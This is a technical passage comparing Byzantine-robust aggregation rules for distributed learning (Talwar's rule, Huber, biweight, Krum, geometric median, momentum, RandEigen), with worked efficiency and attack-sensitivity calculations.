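With Huber's constant, 1.345, Talwar's rule would have an efficiency of only 38.7%, compared with 63.7% for the median. About 18% of honest inputs lie beyond 1.345σ. The Huber estimator still gives each of them a pull of 1.345, while Talwar's rule discards them and loses the information they carry about the centre. Talwar's rule needs a cut-off of about 1.79σ to match the median's efficiency, and 2.08 times Huber's cut-off to reach 95%.

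| c | Efficiency | Honest inputs rejected | Worst-case sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.9% | 4.6% | 2.71σ |
| 2.5 | 90.0% | 1.2% | 2.78σ |
| 2.7955 | 95.0% | 0.52% | 2.94σ |
| 3 | 97.1% | 0.27% | 3.09σ |
| 3.368 | 99.0% | 0.08% | 3.40σ |

An input just inside the cut-off has full weight, so its pull equals its distance, 2.7955. This is more than twice the greatest pull under the Huber function (1.345) or the biweight (1.34). The worst-case sensitivity is 2.94σ, against 1.64σ for the Huber function and 1.77σ for the biweight. A smaller constant lowers it only slightly, because the sensitivity is the cut-off divided by the efficiency, which also falls. No choice of c brings it below 2.69σ. If ten of 100 workers send values just inside the cut-off and the server knows σ, the estimate shifts by 0.33σ, against 0.18σ for the Huber estimator. If the same ten send values beyond the cut-off,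 the estimate does not shift.

Inputs near the cut-off also make the estimate unstable, because the term 2cφ(c) depends on how many inputs lie there. If 10% of the inputs are bad and are spread evenly within a quarter of σ of the two cut-offs, half of them around each, the large-sample variance is about ten times σ²/n. With the same inputs, the biweight's variance is 1.7 times σ²/n.

Variance sensitivity, the measure from Shevlyakov and colleagues that Li and colleagues used against the Huber function, does not capture this because it treats outliers as equally likely anywhere on the real line. By that standard Talwar's rule looks reasonable, with a value of 16.1 at 95% efficiency, compared with 13.2 for the biweight and infinity for the Huber estimator and the median. The lowest possible value on normal data is 7.1. But a Byzantine worker can choose where to put its value, so an average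 over all positions is a poor measure of the harm it can do. Shevlyakov and colleagues favour a compromise between Talwar's rule and the biweight, ψ(r) = r(1 − (r/c)²) inside the cut-off, which falls to zero without a jump. They proved that it gives the best guaranteed variance sensitivity over all distributions with bounded variance.

### Ten workers by hand

Suppose ten workers send these values for one parameter:

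−60, −4, −3, −2, 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 17.4

The median is 0.5. The distances from it, in order, are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 4.5, 6.5, 16.9 and 60.5, so their median, the MAD, is 4. The scale is 1.4826 × 4 = 5.93, and the cut-off is 2.7955 × 5.93 = 16.58. The server keeps this cut-off fixed while it repeats the other steps.

| Round | Centre | Accepted range | Rejected | Average of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
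| 1 | 0.5 | −16.08 to 17.08 | −60 and 17.4 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.875 | −15.70 to 17.45 | −60 | 2.711 |
| 3 | 2.711 | −13.87 to 19.29 | −60 | 2.711 |

In the second round the centre has moved up just enough to readmit 17.4, and the estimate settles at 2.711. If the last worker had sent 17.5, the server would have rejected it in the second round too, and the estimate would have stayed at 0.875. This change of 0.1 in one input moves the result by 1.84, or 0.31 scale units, about the typical random error of an average of ten inputs. The same change moves the plain average by 0.01 and the biweight by about 0.006, and does not move the median or the Huber estimate.

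For a last value of 17.5, the procedure can settle at either 0.875 or 2.722, and 2.722 has the lower total loss (8.9 against 9.3). A server that searched for the lowest loss would keep the last worker until its value passed 18.46, and the estimate would jump there instead, so a different search method can move the jump but not remove it.

Some software stops after the first round. Kohl's *skippedMean* documents an R function that drops every value more than 3 MADs from the median and averages the rest. On the ten values it would give 2.711 if its MAD includes the factor 1.4826, because the accepted range then reaches 18.29, and 0.875 if it uses the raw MAD. Stopping early makes almost no difference in large normal samples, because only 4.5% of the previous centre's error carries over in each round. With c = 2.7955, one round starting from the median gives an efficiency of 95%.

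If Talwar's rule starts from the median and keeps the MAD fixed, it has the same breakdown guarantee as the biweight. The guarantee holds as long as more than 53% of the workers are honest.

Talwar's rule can reject too many observations if it starts from a poor fit. O'Leary started from an ordinary least-squares fit and tightened the cut-off to 2.5σ over four steps. In a simulated problem with 100 observations, 20 unknown coefficients and 30 large outliers, the Talwar runs that finished rejected 88 to 90 observations, leaving too few to determine the coefficients. The Huber function gave no solution in that test, so the poor start did not affect Talwar's rule alone.

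O'Leary also fitted house prices in 506 census tracts of Boston with four weight functions, each of which flagged between 59 and 61 outliers. The three functions that never reduce an outlier's pull to zero gave coefficients within 0.04 of one another, but one of the Talwar coefficients differed from theirs by about 0.25. Because the number of outliers was almost the same, the difference probably arises because Talwar's function discards them instead of limiting their pull. The true coefficients are unknown, so we cannot tell from these data which fit is better.

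### Aggregators that discard a set number of updates

Several aggregators in Byzantine learning also discard some updates and average the rest, but they fix the number to discard instead of the cut-off distance. Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, usually with m = n − f. Iterative outlier removal repeatedly removes the update farthest from the current average until f are gone, then averages the rest. FABA is a version that weights all updates equally. IOS is a version for networks without a central server, where each machine combines its neighbours' updates with its own and never discards its own.

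Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024), in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, plotted the sensitivity curves of these rules and found them very similar to Talwar's. The curves rise in a roughly straight line and return to zero for distant inputs. Multi-Krum's curve rises in steps, because individual updates enter or leave the average as the added input moves. Schroth and colleagues also describe Talwar's rule as responding linearly to small changes in an input, which is true inside the cut-off but not at the edge, where the ten-worker estimate jumped.

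In the ten-worker example, iterative removal with f = 1 discards −60 and gives 2.711. With f = 2 it also discards 17.4 and gives 0.875. Talwar's rule gave these same two answers for 17.4 and 17.5. A fixed count prevents the jump between 17.4 and 17.5 but creates another well inside the range of ordinary values. With f = 2, if the last worker sends 7.1, the server discards −60 and −4 and gets 2.26. If that worker sends 7.2, its value is now the more distant one, so the server discards 7.2 instead of −4 and gets 0.875.

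Discarding a fixed number of inputs also reduces precision when every worker is honest. In large normal samples, iterative removal in one coordinate is as efficient as Talwar's rule with the cut-off that rejects the same share of inputs. The trimmed mean loses far less efficiency when it drops the same total share.

| Share discarded | Equivalent c | Efficiency, farthest inputs removed | Efficiency, trimmed mean |
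|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52% | 2.80 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 1.96 | 72% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 1.64 | 56% | 97.4% |
| 20% | 1.28 | 35% | 94.3% |

Unlike the trimmed mean, iterative removal can drop more inputs from one end than from the other. If the honest inputs happen to lean upward, their average does too, and the inputs farthest from it are more often low. Discarding these raises the estimate further.

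A server that plans for 10% attackers would either remove 10% of the inputs by distance, which gives an efficiency of 56%, or trim 10% from each end, which gives 94%. This comparison applies to one coordinate at a time. Multi-Krum and iterative removal normally measure distances between whole gradient vectors, which loses much less efficiency. A server can also keep Talwar's loss and set the threshold from the number of attackers, as the truncated-quadratic aggregator does.

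## An experiment with every aggregator tuned to 95% efficiency

Aggregators are hard to compare if some are more precise than others on honest data. In 2023, Schroth and colleagues compared them at nearly equal efficiency by tuning the trimmed mean (α = 0.0688), Talwar's rule (c = 2.7955) and the biweight (c = 4.685) to a nominal 95%. They also included the average and the median as the two extremes.

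The experiment had 32 agents and no central server. Each pair of agents was connected with 70% probability, so an agent combined about 23 models on average, including its own. As in the REF-Diffusion experiment, the task was a linear regression with ten coefficients, and the agents exchanged models and combined them one coordinate at a time. Every honest agent had mostly honest neighbours.

### Without attackers

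The average converged fastest and the median slowest, which Schroth and colleagues consider consistent with the two rules' efficiencies. But efficiency compares variances, which matter most near the solution. Early in training, speed depends more on how far each rule moves the model.

With one observation, the gradient for a coefficient is the prediction error multiplied by one of the inputs. The two are correlated, so the gradients are skewed and their median lies closer to zero than their average does. If the model's error is spread evenly over the ten coefficients and the noise is still negligible, the median is about 28% of the average, so it moves the model less than a third as far in each round.

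The 95% figure is also approximate. The trimmed mean's efficiency is 96%, as calculated earlier. The paper divides by the MAD without mentioning the factor 1.4826. If the simulations left it out, the efficiency was about 80% for the biweight and 69% for Talwar's rule.

### With attackers

Schroth and colleagues tried four attacks. In the simplest, the malicious agents send a huge constant. Each of the other three targets one of the tuned rules. The malicious agents know the rule and can see the honest models, and they all send the value where the rule's sensitivity curve is highest. This value is close enough to the honest models that the rule does not reject it.

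Huge values did the most harm to the average, and the attacks on the trimmed mean and Talwar's rule did the most harm to their targets. The attack on the biweight, however, did slightly more harm to Talwar's rule than to the biweight. This is because Talwar's rule gives full weight to inputs 2.10σ from the centre, where the biweight's pull peaks. At that distance, the sensitivity is 2.21σ for Talwar's rule and 1.77σ for the biweight.

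Under targeted attack, all the rules diverged, meaning that the error kept growing as training went on.

### Sensitivity at equal efficiency

Aggregators tuned to the same efficiency still differ greatly in worst-case sensitivity. The table also lists the largest shift that 10% of the workers can cause in large normal samples, first with σ known and then with the MAD as the scale.

| Rule | Efficiency | Worst-case sensitivity | Shift, σ known | Shift, MAD |
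|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 64% | 1.25σ | 0.14σ | 0.14σ |
| Huber, c = 1.345 | 95% | 1.64σ | 0.18σ | 0.20σ |
| Biweight, c = 4.685 | 95% | 1.77σ | 0.20σ | 0.21σ |
| Talwar, c = 2.7955 | 95% | 2.94σ | 0.33σ | 0.36σ |
| Trimmed mean, α = 0.0688 | 96% | 1.72σ | no limit | no limit |
| Average | 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

When σ is known, the shifts are close to the sensitivity multiplied by the ratio of attackers to honest workers, here 1/9. Estimating σ with the MAD makes the shifts larger because the attackers inflate the MAD by about 15%, which widens every cut-off.

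The trimmed mean has no limit here because 10% is more than it trims from each end. In a 2024 follow-up, Schroth and colleagues plotted its curve for several shares of attackers. When that share exceeds α, the curve becomes a rising line, like that of the average. With 23 models and α = 0.0688, an agent that rounds down drops one value from each end, so two malicious neighbours can defeat it. If three of the 32 agents are malicious, an honest agent has a 78% chance of being connected to at least two of them.

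Among the three M-estimators with 95% efficiency, Huber's has the smallest shift, and hardly any other monotone ψ function does better. In *Efficiency Constrained Bias Robust Estimation of Location*, Martin and Zamar (1991) looked for the nondecreasing ψ function that gives the smallest maximum bias at a given efficiency. When σ is known, the solution is almost identical to Huber's function. They conclude that raising the efficiency from 64% to between 90% and 95% increases the maximum bias only slightly.

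Martin and Zamar also tested whether the worst-case sensitivity is a good enough guide for choosing c. They looked for the most efficient Huber estimator whose maximum bias is at most 10% above the median's. The exact calculation gave nearly the same c for every share of bad inputs, with an efficiency of about 85%. Using the sensitivity instead gave values of c that were too large, so the bias was 22% above the median's with 10% bad inputs and 63% above it with 30%.

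This result does not cover redescending functions, which do better when outliers are far away. In the simulations of *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, with distant outliers on one side, the median had a bias of about 0.32σ and the Huber estimator about 0.41σ. Neither improved with more data, while the biweight's bias shrank towards zero. The biweight is therefore the better choice for a server where only gross errors are likely.

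In a small group, the median and the Huber estimator can be about equally robust. For estimators whose ψ never decreases, Ke and Avella Medina give an exact formula for the worst shift that m changed inputs can cause when the scale is known. The worst shift comes from replacing the m lowest values with very large ones, or the m highest with very large negative ones. In the five measurements used earlier, with the scale fixed at 0.0445, changing one value moves the Huber estimate by at most 0.027 and the median by at most 0.030. Changing two values moves the Huber estimate by at most 0.065 and the median by at most 0.060.

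### One round and many rounds

A rule's error in one round is the shift caused by the attackers plus the random error from noise in the honest gradients. The mean squared error is the square of the shift plus the variance of the random error.

Suppose two of 20 workers are attackers who send huge values on the same side, and σ is known. The large-sample formulas give the Huber estimator a squared shift of 0.033σ² and a variance of 0.059σ², and the median a squared shift of 0.020σ² and a variance of 0.088σ². The Huber estimator is therefore more accurate in a single round.

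Training combines many rounds, however, and averaging them reduces independent noise but not a push that keeps its direction.

| Rounds averaged | Mean squared error, Huber | Mean squared error, median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.092σ² | 0.107σ² |
| 2 | 0.063σ² | 0.063σ² |
| 3 | 0.053σ² | 0.049σ² |
| 10 | 0.039σ² | 0.028σ² |
| 100 | 0.034σ² | 0.020σ² |

The two rules have equal error after two rounds, and the median has lower error from the third round on. Talwar's rule does worse than either when attackers sit just inside its cut-off. Its squared shift is then 0.11σ², as large as the median's total error in one round.

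Without attackers, both rules have only random error, so the Huber estimator is better no matter how many rounds the server averages. The 95% target is therefore a good choice if the server's operator expects honest workers, but a poor one if the operator expects a persistent attack.

Fraiman and colleagues found the same effect in confidence intervals. They drew 10,000 samples for each setting and computed the usual 95% interval around the Huber estimate with c = 1.345. With 10% of the inputs placed at 4σ, the interval contained the true centre in 91% of samples of 20, 67% of samples of 100 and 39% of samples of 200. Coverage fell because more data made the interval narrower but left it centred on the wrong value.

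They also calculated which Huber constant gives the shortest interval that stays valid under contamination. With 10% bad inputs and a 95% interval, the best constant is 0.79 for 20 inputs, 0.53 for 100 and 0.34 for 500. Averaging 25 rounds of 20 workers is roughly like one round of 500, so the best constant for training is closer to 0.34, which is about 75% efficient.

### From a small push to divergence

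The error kept growing in the experiment, although from these figures we would expect it to settle at a small value. The shift is a fixed multiple of the spread of the honest gradients. In this regression, that spread grows as the model moves away from the solution, because each gradient is proportional to the prediction error. Each shift that moves the model away therefore makes the next one larger.

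The effect is easiest to calculate for the median. Suppose every agent hears from every other, there are many agents, and the model's error is spread evenly over the ten coefficients. A gradient from one observation then has the correct sign in a given coordinate at most 60% of the time. The median moves the coefficient the right way only if more than half of all the updates, including those of the attackers, have the correct sign:

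0.60 · (1 − δ) > 0.5

This requires δ to be below about 17%. Above that, the median moves the model away from the solution in every coordinate, and the error keeps growing as training continues.

The limit depends on the number of coefficients. With one coefficient and no noise, a gradient always has the correct sign, so the limit is 50%, the median's breakdown point. With 100 coefficients, a gradient has the correct sign only 53% of the time, so the limit is 6%. The usual breakdown point doesn't reflect this dependence because it is calculated with the honest updates held fixed.

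Below the limit, the error settles, but at a high level. With 10% attackers, the median would settle about 0.02 away from each true coefficient. With the follow-up experiment's 30 agents and step size of 0.05, the squared error would be about 50 times that of the average without attackers.

This happens only if the attackers push in the same direction every round. In the 2024 experiments, Schroth and colleagues had malicious agents send huge values to agents that used the median, and varied only the direction of those values. Choosing a new random direction each round did the least harm, because the pushes partly cancelled. Values opposed to the honest update slowed training when there were few attackers and stopped it when there were more.

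### The 2024 experiment

The follow-up used 30 agents, again connected with a probability of 70%, and included more aggregators. Its attack also targeted the peak of the sensitivity curve but kept the direction nearly constant from round to round. Besides the regression, Schroth and colleagues trained a classifier on the MNIST handwritten digits, dividing the images randomly and equally among the agents and using batches of 32.

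Without attackers, the average, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and iterative outlier removal all reached about 98% accuracy on the digits, while the median and the geometric median reached about 96%. In the regression, the average converged fastest, and the coordinate-wise M-estimators were faster than the median. Versions of the biweight and Talwar's rule that treat each model as a whole vector were much slower.

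Under attack, the coordinate-wise Huber rule fell to about 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten digits at random. Iterative outlier removal also lost more accuracy to the targeted attack than to the other two attacks. One of those sends huge values. The other, "A Little Is Enough", hides malicious gradients within the spread of honest ones without using knowledge of the aggregator.

The Huber rule in this experiment differs from the standard one in two ways. Its cut-off is set so that 80% of honest values lie inside it, which gives c = 1.28 for a single coordinate. Beyond the cut-off, an input's weight falls with the square of its distance rather than with the distance itself, so its pull on the estimate shrinks as c²/|r| instead of staying constant. By the variance formula, this rule has an efficiency of 84% and a worst-case sensitivity of 1.89σ. It is both less precise and easier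 to move than the standard estimator with c = 1.345.

This difference explains why huge values did little harm in the experiment. Under this rule, a value 1,000 scale units away has a pull of only 0.0016. Under the standard Huber estimator, it would pull as hard as any other value beyond the cut-off, so the simple attack and the targeted one should do about the same damage.

Every rule that Schroth and colleagues attacked failed, and they concluded that an absolutely robust aggregator may be impossible, since any rule that uses information from neighbours gives attackers some influence. However, their experiments used no memory of earlier rounds, and Karimireddy and colleagues had already proved that rules without memory leave a permanent error. Schroth and colleagues suggested defending with random choice and greater trust in an agent's own estimate, while Karimireddy and colleagues had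 proposed momentum.

### Choosing the aggregator at random

*MixTailor* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the server draw a rule at random from a pool in every round, after the updates have arrived. The attacker may know the pool but not which rule will be drawn, so it cannot tailor its updates to that rule's weakest point.

They proved that the method works if enough of the pool resists a given attack. Suppose the attack defeats q of the M rules. Let λ be the greatest length of a defeated rule's expected output, L a bound on the length of the true gradient, and β the least amount by which the other rules' outputs point along it. The mixture is then robust if

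M/q > 1 + λL/β

If the attack can make one rule's output arbitrarily long, λ has no upper bound and no pool is large enough. The pool therefore cannot include the plain average.

They tested a pool of 64 rules with 12 workers, two of them malicious. The pool contained variants of the median, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan (a combination of a selection rule and a trimmed mean). In the hardest test on handwritten digits, the attacker tried several attack strengths each round and used the most damaging one. Accuracy was about 92% with the random mixture, 85% to 87% with the median, 83% to 85% with Krum, and 97.6% with an average of the honest gradients alone.

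The result probably makes the mixture look better than it is. The attacker optimised against the server's actual rule when that was the median or Krum, but for the mixture it optimised against one rule drawn from the pool, usually not the one the server drew. A stronger attacker would choose the value that does the most harm on average over the whole pool. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues report that under each attack some rule in the pool did better than the mixture. The mixture took 4,980 microseconds per round, compared with 153 for the median.

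Schroth and colleagues point out that the sensitivity curve of a random mixture is the average of its members' curves. A mixture of Talwar's rule and the plain average is therefore not robust, but the mixture of the median and the biweight that they used in their simulations is. Its curve peaks at 1.51σ, midway between the median's 1.25σ and the biweight's 1.77σ. The mixture is more precise than the median alone but easier to attack, and so is a single Huber estimator.

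Mixing can help when the peaks lie in different places. Schroth and colleagues suggest varying the tuning constants at random as well. If a server switches between c = 2.5 and c = 3.368 in Talwar's rule, no single value is the worst for both. The averaged curve peaks at 2.65σ, slightly below 2.69σ, the lowest peak possible with a fixed constant.

However, no mixture of such rules can have a lower peak than the median. In large normal samples, the product of an unbiased rule's sensitivity curve and the input's distance from the centre, averaged over honest inputs, is always σ². The same is true of an average of several curves. Since honest inputs are on average 0.798σ from the centre, the curve must reach at least σ/0.798, or 1.25σ, somewhere. Choosing a rule at random can hide which value is worst, but an attacker who knows the pool can still do at least as much harm on average as against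 the median.

### Trusting one's own estimate

In a network without a server, each honest agent can trust only its own model, so self-centred clipping uses that model as the reference point. If a neighbour's model is farther away than a threshold, the agent moves it back to the threshold distance. The agent then averages all the models. This limits a single neighbour's influence even if it sends a huge value.

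Without attackers, this method was among the most accurate in the 2024 experiment. Under attack, the choice of threshold became a weakness. When the agents calculated the threshold from the models they received, huge values did the most damage in the regression, probably because they raised the threshold. An attack at right angles to the honest update was also effective. Schroth and colleagues leave the best attack on this rule as an open question, so the method may be less robust than the results indicate.

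An agent also loses precision when it gives its own model more weight. Suppose it gives its own model half the weight and a robust combination of the other models the other half. This halves any shift the attackers cause in the combination. But the agent's own noise alone contributes a variance of 0.25σ², so the result is never more precise than an average of four models, however many neighbours the agent has. An agent that used only its own model would be immune to attack, but in the regression such agents could not reach the low error of those that cooperated. A server in ordinary distributed training has no model of its own, and the nearest substitute is the result of the previous round.

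### Momentum

The shifts in the table above are all multiples of σ, so reducing the honest spread reduces every shift in proportion. Worker-side momentum does this. If a worker keeps a share β of its old average and adds a share 1 − β of the new gradient, the variance of its noise eventually falls by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β), provided the true gradient changes slowly. With β = 0.9, the variance falls by a factor of 19 and the spread by a factor of 4.4.

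| Rule | Shift with 10% attackers | Shift with momentum of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.14σ | 0.032σ |
| Huber | 0.18σ | 0.042σ |
| Biweight | 0.20σ | 0.045σ |
| Talwar | 0.33σ | 0.076σ |

With momentum, even Talwar's rule shifts less than the median does without it. Momentum therefore matters more than the choice between these rules, though it doesn't change their order. It also raises the fraction of attackers at which the median diverges in the ten-coefficient regression. A gradient averaged with momentum has the correct sign about 90% of the time instead of 60%, so the median could withstand roughly 45% attackers instead of 17%, as long as the model moves slowly.

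Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum on CIFAR-10 images with 25 workers, of whom five were Byzantine in three of the attacks and 11 in the fourth. Batches of 32 made the honest gradients noisy, which helps attackers. Without momentum, every robust rule lost significant accuracy under the "A Little Is Enough" attack. Momentum generally improved all the rules, and more momentum made the results steadier.

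In their analysis, the error after T rounds is of order

σ · √((1/n + δ)/T)

The term δ does not shrink as workers are added. With 20 workers and δ = 0.1, the sum in the brackets is 0.15, compared with 0.05 without attackers. Training would therefore need about three times as many rounds to reach the same error, ignoring constants. Under this analysis, the steps should also be smaller and the momentum higher as the number of attackers grows.

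Experiments showed that momentum helps against Byzantine workers before there was a proof. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), El Mhamdi and colleagues were the first to discuss its usefulness for this purpose. The same paper criticizes centred clipping, Karimireddy and colleagues' aggregator, because it requires knowing the variance of the gradients in advance, which is seldom possible in practice.

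*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (2024) lists two other methods that shrink the spread of honest gradients. In SAGA, each worker stores an old gradient for every data point and uses these to cancel part of the noise. In VR-MARINA, workers occasionally compute a gradient from all their data and otherwise send small corrections to it. Like momentum, these methods reduce the noise from small batches but not heterogeneity.

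## Thresholds for whole gradient vectors

The constants 1.345, 4.685 and 2.7955 were derived for a single coordinate. Many aggregators instead treat each worker's update as a point in d-dimensional space and limit or reject it according to its distance from the centre. The single-coordinate constants fail here because the typical distance of an honest update grows with the number of parameters, d.

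### How far away an honest update lies

Suppose the deviations of honest updates from the centre are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The squared distance of an honest update from the centre is a sum over the d parameters of squares that average σ² each, so the typical distance is σ√d. With ten parameters that is about 3.2σ, and with a million it is 1,000σ. The standard deviation of the distance is only about 0.7σ however large d is, so with a million parameters nearly all honest updates lie between 998σ and 1,002σ from the centre.

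The vector form of Talwar's rule averages all updates within a distance cσ of the centre. Its efficiency follows from the same formula as before, (E[ψ′])²/E[ψ²], applied to one coordinate. Let Z be an honest update's deviation from the centre in units of σ, |Z| its length and Z₁ its first coordinate.

1. The pull on the first coordinate is Z₁ if |Z| ≤ c and 0 otherwise. All coordinates are alike, so E[ψ²] is the average of |Z|²/d, counting rejected updates as 0.
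2. E[ψ′] has to include the updates that enter and leave at the edge of the ball when the estimate moves. For normal data, integration by parts takes care of this and gives E[ψ′] = E[ψ·Z₁], which is the same number as E[ψ²].
3. One factor cancels, so the efficiency is the average of |Z|²/d over the accepted updates, again with 0 for the rejected ones.
4. |Z|² has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Multiplying its density by t/d turns it into the density for d + 2 degrees of freedom.

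The result is

efficiency = P(χ² with d + 2 degrees of freedom ≤ c²)

For d = 1 this is the formula with three degrees of freedom that gave 2.7955. The next table shows how that constant changes as d increases.

| d | Typical honest distance | Efficiency at c = 2.7955 | Honest updates rejected | c for 95% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1σ | 95% | 0.5% | 2.80 |
| 2 | 1.4σ | 90% | 2% | 3.08 |
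| 5 | 2.2σ | 65% | 17% | 3.75 |
| 10 | 3.2σ | 20% | 65% | 4.59 |
| 20 | 4.5σ | 0.2% | 99% | 5.82 |
| 100 | 10σ | 0% | 100% | 11.25 |

At d = 10 the rule discards about 65% of the honest updates, and the variance of the result is five times that of the average. Raising c to 4.59 restores the efficiency to 95% and reduces the share of honest updates rejected to 2%.

In one coordinate, rejecting 0.5% of the inputs reduced the precision by 5%, because the rejected inputs were the most informative. In many dimensions, every honest update lies at nearly the same distance and carries nearly the same information, so rejecting 5% of them reduces the precision by about 5%. The cut-off also has to be much more accurate. With a million parameters, a cut-off of 995σ would reject every honest update and one of 1,005σ would accept them all. A 0.5% error in the estimated scale is therefore enough to ruin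 a rule that rejects by distance.

### The slow vector rules of 2024

This partly explains why the vector versions of the biweight and of Talwar's rule were so slow in the 2024 regression with ten coefficients. Schroth and colleagues suspected "dimensionality issues" because the agents had few models to combine compared with the number of dimensions. The constants they list, 4.685 for the biweight and 2.7955 for Talwar's rule, are the values for a single coordinate.

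The vector Huber rule's threshold depends on the dimension because it has to contain 80% of honest updates. With ten degrees of freedom, the 80% point of the chi-squared distribution gives c = 3.67. The same kind of calculation gives the efficiencies of Talwar's rule, the biweight and this Huber rule.

| Vector rule, d = 10 | c | Efficiency | c for 95% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talwar | 2.7955 | 20% | 4.59 |
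| Biweight | 4.685 | 67% | 7.2 |
| Huber, as used in 2024 | 3.67 | 98% | – |

The biweight rejects only 1.5% of honest updates at this constant, but it gives the rest very unequal weights that average about a third.

These figures assume that σ is known and equal in all directions. In the experiment, each agent estimated a scatter matrix, which describes the spread in every direction, from the roughly 21 models it had received. A scatter matrix for ten coefficients has 55 distinct entries, so the estimates must have been rough, and their errors change the effective cut-off.

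Efficiency cannot be the whole explanation either, because the vector biweight was much slower than the coordinate-wise median even though their efficiencies are similar, at 67% and 64%. The shape of the gradient distribution probably explains the rest. An observation's gradient is long when its prediction error is large, and long gradients contribute most of the progress. Early in training, before noise matters, the tenth of observations with the largest prediction errors contributes 44% of the average gradient. A rule that discounts distant updates gives less weight to these long gradients.

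On MNIST the gap was small. The vector Huber rule was the most accurate of the M-estimators, at about 98%, and the vector Talwar rule was the least accurate, at about 96%. An image classifier has far more than 20 parameters, so with a known scale and c = 2.7955 Talwar's rule would have rejected every update and learned nothing. Either the estimated scale was much larger than the true one, or the procedure returned its starting value when it rejected every update. The second explanation would fit the median's accuracy, which was also about 96%.

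### The geometric median needs no constant

The geometric median has no threshold to choose, because each update pulls on it with the same force, whatever its distance. Its efficiency on normal data is

(average length of Z)² / d

In one dimension this efficiency is 2/π, or 64%, the same as the median's. It is 79% for d = 2, 91% for d = 5, 95.1% for d = 10 and 99.5% for d = 100. It rises with d because the reweighting procedure weights each update by the inverse of its distance. When all honest updates are about equally far away, they get about equal weights, and the result is close to their average.

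The geometric median is also the limit of the standard vector Huber rule as its threshold goes to zero, so at d = 10 that rule's efficiency stays between 95% and 100% for every threshold. A badly chosen threshold lowers the Huber rule's efficiency by a few per cent, but it can lower a redescending rule's efficiency to nearly zero.

In the 2024 regression, the geometric median nevertheless converged more slowly than the coordinate-wise M-estimators, which Schroth and colleagues attribute to the higher efficiency of the latter. But for normal updates in ten dimensions, the geometric median matches the 95% efficiency for which they tuned the coordinate-wise rules, so efficiency cannot explain the difference. Skewed gradients are again the likelier cause, because a median does not follow the few long gradients as an average does. The formula also assumes an equal spread in all directions. If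 most of the noise lies along a few directions, the honest distances vary more and the efficiency falls, to 64% when all of the noise lies along one.

### The attacker's gain from dimension

Precision on honest data improves with the dimension, but so does the attacker's reach. Each honest update pulls with a force of 1, in a direction that is nearly unrelated to that of the other honest updates. When the estimate moves a short distance s, the average honest pull back towards the centre is about s/(σ√d), since the pull's direction turns only slightly if the update is far away. If f Byzantine workers all pull the same way, the forces balance at

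s ≈ σ√d · f/(n − f)

With 10% attackers, the geometric median can move 0.36σ for ten parameters, 11σ for 10,000 and 112σ for a million. The coordinate-wise median has the same problem, because a shift of 0.14σ in each of d coordinates gives a total shift of 0.14σ√d. But attackers can move the geometric median the full distance in any direction, while the coordinate-wise median moves furthest in directions that involve all coordinates equally and only 0.14σ along a single coordinate.

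The length of the ordinary noise in an average of 100 updates also grows with √d and is about 0.1σ√d, so the attack is never much longer than the noise. But the noise points in a random direction, so its component along any direction fixed in advance is only about 0.1σ. The attackers can put their whole 11σ or 112σ along one such direction, for example directly against the true gradient.

A test of distances does not stop this. With 10,000 parameters, an honest update deviates by about 100σ in total but by only about σ along any one direction. An attacker can put a deviation of 100σ along a single direction and still pass the test.

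### Aggregators that avoid the growth

Some aggregators look for such directions. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, divide aggregation rules into weak and strong. They count the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median as weak. The error bound for weak rules grows as √d times the largest standard deviation of the honest updates in any direction. For strong rules, the factor multiplying that standard deviation does not depend on d.

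Most practical strong rules use a procedure called iterative filtering:

1. Compute the average of the updates and the direction along which they vary most.
2. Measure how far each update lies from the average along that direction.
3. Remove each update with a probability proportional to this distance, so that the farthest one always goes.
4. Repeat until the variance along the worst direction falls below a threshold, or after 2f rounds.

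Filtering works because attackers cannot move the average without increasing the variance. To shift the average by b along some direction, a fraction δ of the updates must lie about b/δ away, which adds about b²/δ to the variance. If filtering stops once the variance is at most nine times the honest variance σ², 10% attackers can shift the average by at most about 0.9σ, in any number of dimensions.

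The server needs the honest variance to set the threshold, and an adaptive attack called HiDRA places its vectors just below a known threshold. Finding the worst direction is also slow. According to Lee and colleagues, the number of operations in earlier strong rules grows at least as fast as d², which is too slow for models with a billion parameters.

Their own rule, RandEigen, randomly projects the updates onto a number of dimensions proportional to log d and finds the worst direction there. It replaces the threshold with a convergence check, so filtering stops when the largest variance no longer changes between rounds, or when fewer than a share 1 − 5δ of the updates remain. The running time is then proportional to nd, apart from logarithmic factors. In their tests, RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as the earlier filter with 1,000 dimensions and over 300 times as fast above 8,000.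 It countered ten attacks, including HiDRA, and reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points when there was no attack. The logarithmic factor is still substantial, because with the projection error of 0.1 that they used, a billion parameters become roughly 2,000 dimensions, and computing each of them uses every entry of every update.

The proof assumes that fewer than one worker in 12 is Byzantine, although the rule still worked in experiments with 20% Byzantine workers. The proved error factor is √20 · (2/δ + 2), which is about 121 at δ = 0.08 and grows as the Byzantine fraction δ shrinks. This bound is surely far above the rule's real error.

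The bounds for weak rules can also be tightened when there are few workers. The variance of n updates can spread over at most n − 1 directions, so their total standard deviation is at most √(n − 1) times the largest one in any direction. With 100 workers, the factor √d in these bounds can therefore be replaced by at most 10. For the trimmed mean with eight attackers among 100 workers, the exact κ of 0.095 gives an error of at most 2.9 times the largest honest standard deviation for a model of any size, compared with the proved bound of 121 times.

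A similar effect applies to the bound for strong rules, which uses the variance of the honest updates actually sent. With 100 workers, a million parameters and equal noise in every direction, the largest standard deviation of those updates in any direction is about 100σ. Strong rules are most useful when the server combines many vectors, such as gradients from single training examples, and less useful with a few dozen workers.

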